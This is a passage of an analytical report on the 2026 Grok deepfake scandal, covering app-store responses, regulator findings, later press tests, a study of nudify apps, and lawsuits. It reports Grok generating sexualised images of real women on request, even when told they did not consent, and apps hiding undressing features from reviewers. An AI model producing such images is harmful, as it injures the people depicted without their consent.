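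Two of Apple's three reasons for hurrying Parler applied at least as strongly to Grok, because the violations were egregious and the harm was continuing by the hour. It is unclear whether Apple had warned xAI before January. Parler was also harder to negotiate with. It told Apple at times that it did not want to moderate content at all, while xAI kept submitting new versions. That difference is a fair reason to give xAI a second chance, but a weaker reason to keep offering the app to new users in the meantime.

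Apple's warning to Parler also got more publicity. Apple sent it through a private developer portal, but people associated with Parler shared it, and The Federalist, a conservative publication, reported it almost immediately. xAI kept Apple's warning private, so the public wasn't watching to see whether Apple would carry out its threat.

### Favouritism, and a lawsuit in the background

The senators had already accused the stores of treating Grok more leniently than ICEBlock. When Apple's threat became public, a MacRumors commenter argued that Apple would have removed a small developer's app first and asked for a fix afterwards. The commenter contrasted this with Tim Cook's assurance that "We treat every developer the same".

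Apple treated Grok more leniently than ICEBlock, Tumblr and Parler, all of which it removed from the App Store. Apple's defence is that it followed its usual procedure by giving xAI a chance to fix the problem. By its own figures, most developers who break the rules get that chance. But those figures mainly cover submissions that Apple rejected before release. Grok was already in the store and causing harm, so other live apps are a better comparison.

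Apple's leniency does not prove that it favoured xAI. Apple may have thought that continuing to negotiate with xAI would reduce the abuse faster than a removal that left existing copies working. The missing dates also matter, because Apple could defend three days of negotiation more easily than three weeks.

Musk's companies were also suing Apple at the time. They had accused it in 2025 of suppressing apps like Grok in the App Store (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*). They said this benefited OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (AppleInsider, 2026, *Elon Musk's X corp files to dismiss App Store favoritism case*). The companies moved to drop the case in September 2026.

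There is no public evidence that X and xAI's lawsuit against Apple affected Apple's decision about Grok either way. Apple's lawyers had some reason to advise caution, because removing Grok in January would have given the two companies a new grievance. But the companies' theory that Apple wanted to hold Grok back would suggest that Apple had a motive to remove it.

### Google's silence

Google has not published a reply to the January letter. It did not respond to Smalley's request for comment on the day of the letter. As of early December 2026, there is no public record that Google rejected an update, threatened xAI or took any other action against X or Grok.

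The senators wrote to Google again in November, about nudify apps more generally. The press release about those letters, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), refers to their earlier concern that X and Grok had remained available but does not mention any answer from Google. In the commentary *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, UltraViolet's campaign director, Sherman (2026), wrote that both stores were still offering Grok in December.

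Google's empty record does not show that it did nothing, since Apple's record looked equally empty until April. But Apple's conduct is not evidence of Google's, because the two companies can act separately. Apple told Lee and Buck that it had not consulted Google about Parler.

Google may also have benefited from Apple's work, because any change xAI made on its servers to satisfy Apple could have reached Android users without Google having to ask for it.

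## Did the changes stop the abuse, and what have the stores and lawmakers done since?

The number of sexualised images on X fell within weeks, but people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok months after Apple approved the updated app.

AI Forensics found that more than half of the Grok images in its first sample, from the last week of December, showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen to close to 10%, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Most of that fall probably came before X announced, on 14 January, its limits on editing photographs of real people.

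xAI gave the Commissioner an explanation that it had not given the public. It said that on 8 January, the day of the paywall, it also stopped the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January, it extended the block to Grok inside X and to the separate Grok app and website, which X's public statement that day did not mention.

In February, Reuters reporters described testing Grok with a series of prompts after X announced its curbs. Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them even when the reporters told it that the people depicted did not consent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

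### What the later checks found

X told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that X had not given the original total, and that xAI had supplied no figures for the Grok app and website. If X meant half of January's peak, the number of images would still have been enormous, which doesn't fit what journalists were finding by then, so X was probably measuring something else.

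In mid-April, NBC News reported dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted publicly on X over the previous month. Grok had put women in towels, sports bras, skintight Spider-Woman outfits and bunny costumes. Many of the women were pop stars or actors, according to a passage quoted by NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. 9to5Mac reported that the volume was far below January's, but that some users could still get around the restrictions. The journalists counted only the posts they found, so their figure can't be compared directly with January's estimates, which researchers scaled up from large samples.

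X replied that it prohibits users from "generating nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A picture of a singer in a towel may not count as explicit, but in January X had made a broader promise to block edits into "revealing clothing", which covers most of NBC News' examples.

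In June, Wired reported on worse material. It had reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including a politician. The material included full nudity and sexual acts, and some of it looked real. Grok.com does not show when an image was made, so some of these could have been older than the safeguards, although some had appeared on X only days before. X and xAI did not answer Wired's questions, but the material soon disappeared from both sites.

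Wired also made similar requests to other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused them, while Google's Gemini refused one and complied with another. So Grok remained more permissive than most of its competitors, and the deepfakes expert Henry Ajder told Wired that its safeguards were still weaker than theirs.

Even so, researchers told Wired that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. IBTimes UK noted that users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. The complaints are fairly good evidence that the filters had some effect, because the people complaining were trying to make such images and had no reason to flatter xAI.

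On 11 June, the Canadian regulator published its findings that X and xAI had broken privacy law and had not shown that their safeguards worked. It had recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine, the image tool, until they could show this. The companies disagreed with the findings and refused to suspend the tool, but they agreed to an independent annual audit that includes statistics on how well the safeguards work. The audits could produce the first useful figures on private use of Grok, though the companies have promised them to the regulator, not the public.

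### What a 13-year-old could download

By autumn, researchers were asking whether the stores could keep out nudify apps of any kind. On 19 October, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog for large technology companies, published its third investigation of the subject that year.

The group created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old American boy, two with Apple and two with Google. It turned on parental controls for one account in each pair and left the other on default settings. It then searched for 14 terms, from "nudify" to ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor", and downloaded and tested the first 15 apps for each, including sponsored results. Both stores blocked "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple also blocked a fifth term, but the other searches worked.

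The testers used AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. They asked each image or video app to undress a clothed woman, and each face-swapping app to put her face on a naked body. Every account could download dozens of apps that did this, with or without parental controls. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found 135 such apps across both stores. Both companies also showed the boy's accounts adverts for these apps.

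Parental controls failed largely because Apple and Google base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (2026) reported that one of the apps was rated suitable for nine-year-olds. A parent who limits a phone to apps for 13-year-olds gets little protection if the developer has understated the rating.

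The first 15 results are a sensible sample of what a curious teenager would see, but they don't indicate what share of all image apps can undress people, because the group chose search terms likely to turn up such apps.

The investigation's most widely quoted figures, from the analytics firm AppMagic, are that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in global revenue. These totals include people who used the apps only to swap faces with a friend or brighten a holiday photo, so they don't measure how many downloads were for nudifying. The average is about 41 million downloads per app, so the list almost certainly includes some very popular general editors.

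The apps earned the $3.9 billion, and Apple and Google keep only a commission on the payments they handle. Sherman, of UltraViolet, wrongly wrote that the two companies had made the whole sum. In the senators' November press release, Senator Ron Wyden's office put revenue at more than $100 million for a narrower group of apps, which developers had marketed through Meta's adverts as tools for making nonconsensual sexual images.

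Sherman also named Grok as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion, but that does not establish that Grok was one of the 135. The Tech Transparency Project does not mention Grok in its key findings, and the investigation is better evidence of how the stores police image apps in general than of whether xAI had fixed its own.

When Apple and Google removed apps during the investigation, the copies on the test phones kept working. Removing Grok in January would likewise have left installed copies working.

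### Apple's new wording

Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment, Apple announced changes to its App Review Guidelines. The changes explicitly ban apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tighten the rules against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features".

The timing suggests that the investigation pushed Apple to act, or at least to announce the change sooner. Apple may already have been working on it, since three days is a short time to rewrite and approve store rules.

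Apple said in a statement that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after app review, a practice it called a "bait-and-switch". Google spokesman Dan Jackson told the Tech Transparency Project that the company bans sexual apps and apps that can undress people in pictures. He said Google had suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related search terms.

Sherman argued that the new ban might be "empty talk" because Apple's policies already prohibited these apps. She is right that Apple could have removed them before, but the new wording makes the issue harder for Apple to avoid. In January, the rule that came closest to mentioning the victims applied only to services used "primarily" for objectifying people. The new ban specifies the harm and depends on what an app generates, so a developer can't easily defend an app by saying that most people use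 it for something else.

That should matter a good deal for Grok. Read literally, the ban would put most image generators at risk, because it covers a general-purpose chatbot as soon as it makes one such image, and no filter catches everything. Apple will have to decide how many failures it tolerates, and how easily a user must be able to cause them before an app breaks the rule. The fair test would be whether an app makes the images on a plain request, and whether its developer fixes failures promptly. Grok would have failed that test badly in early January. The case was closer by June, when Grok's filters were catching more but it still lagged behind most other chatbots.

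A chatbot can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it has consented, which makes the word "nonconsensual" hard to apply in practice. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that checking consent might be impractical for a service like Grok, but said this did not excuse the company. The obvious way for a developer to comply is to refuse all sexual edits of real people, including the few that the subject wanted.

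Apple seems to have aimed its tighter rule on hidden features at developers who present an app as an innocent photo editor and reveal its other features later. The rule fits Grok poorly, since xAI openly promoted "Spicy" mode.

### The senators write again

Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to Apple and Google again on 18 November, this time including Meta. They had asked for the removal of X and Grok in January, but now they asked how the stores check AI image tools and enforce age limits. According to Wyden's office, the senators doubted the companies' ability to "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval".

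Those questions suit the problem better than a demand to remove one app. Grok had shown that a check before release is not enough, because xAI could change it without an app update. The new letters also make it harder to accuse the senators of singling out a political opponent's company. However, a company can answer the questions without changing anything.

The case for monitoring apps after approval rests partly on new work by AI Forensics, which the senators summarised in their letter to Meta (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). In November, AI Forensics documented a network of 444 apps linked to more than 84,000 adverts on Meta's platforms since 1 January. Some of the apps showed their sexual deepfake features to people who arrived through an advert on Facebook or Instagram, but hid them from people who opened the app directly, which would include app reviewers. These apps can therefore pass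 a review done in good faith.

Meta's figures were much lower. It told Wired that it had found just over 3,000 adverts linked to the network's web domains and had already removed most of them. It also said it had blocked 209 apps from advertising. The senators asked Meta to explain the difference, and how a network apparently linked to an advertiser that Meta had banned in 2025 had kept running for most of a year.

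The senators asked for answers by 9 December, and none of the three companies had published a formal reply by 5 December. According to MacDailyNews, Apple told the press that it had removed 28 of the apps in the Tech Transparency Project's report before receiving it, and had acted against the others that broke its rules. Apple also complained that the researchers had tested older software without its newer parental controls and more detailed age ratings. That is a fair objection to the findings about children's accounts, but it doesn't explain why the apps were in the store.

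Other lawmakers kept writing to Musk. On 1 April, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, urged him to deal with Grok and with other companies' nudify apps on X (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Letter to X re Nudify Apps*, 2026). Ossoff combined one study's estimate for children with another's for women and placed both in December, although most of the images dated from January.

The three senators may soon be able to do more than write letters. Democrats will shortly have a Senate majority, as Sherman pointed out, which would let their committee chairs call hearings and issue subpoenas.

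### Lawsuits and legal threats

In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters demanding that they delete AI nudify apps. Unlike a senator, a city can follow such a letter with a lawsuit, though the letter itself is not a court order. In May, UltraViolet's political arm and more than 50 other groups had asked state attorneys general to investigate the app stores and take legal action against them.

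The largest state cases so far are against Grok's owners, not Apple or Google. Oregon and Virginia filed these separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

Oregon alleges that the companies broke its Unlawful Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks. According to Silverman, the state says Grok lacked standard protections such as adequate testing before release and filters on requests and images. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to win users for a struggling product, and that they "saw a market opportunity for more profits". Both states say Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images. They want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court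 orders to stop the alleged practices, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

Oregon chose sensibly in claiming that the companies misled consumers. The state can compare the companies' promise of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation with what the product did, and may not have to settle who is legally responsible for each image.

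Oregon also points out that X and xAI sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national reporting centre in December and 220,234 in January, but the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both. A more damaging allegation is that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI had submitted since 2025, because the rest lacked information they needed.

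The company, by then called SpaceXSI, responded that "protecting children is non-negotiable" and that it had acted promptly to tighten Grok's protections. It said filters check every prompt and finished image. It blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some users did, but AI Forensics had found that plain requests were enough in early January, so circumvention can't explain all of the abuse.

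xAI has taken the same position in court. In July, it sued a user whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, a step that Dupré described as the first of its kind. People who make such material deserve to face legal consequences, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter a few others. It does nothing to answer the states' claim that the company built and sold a tool without the safeguards it had promised.
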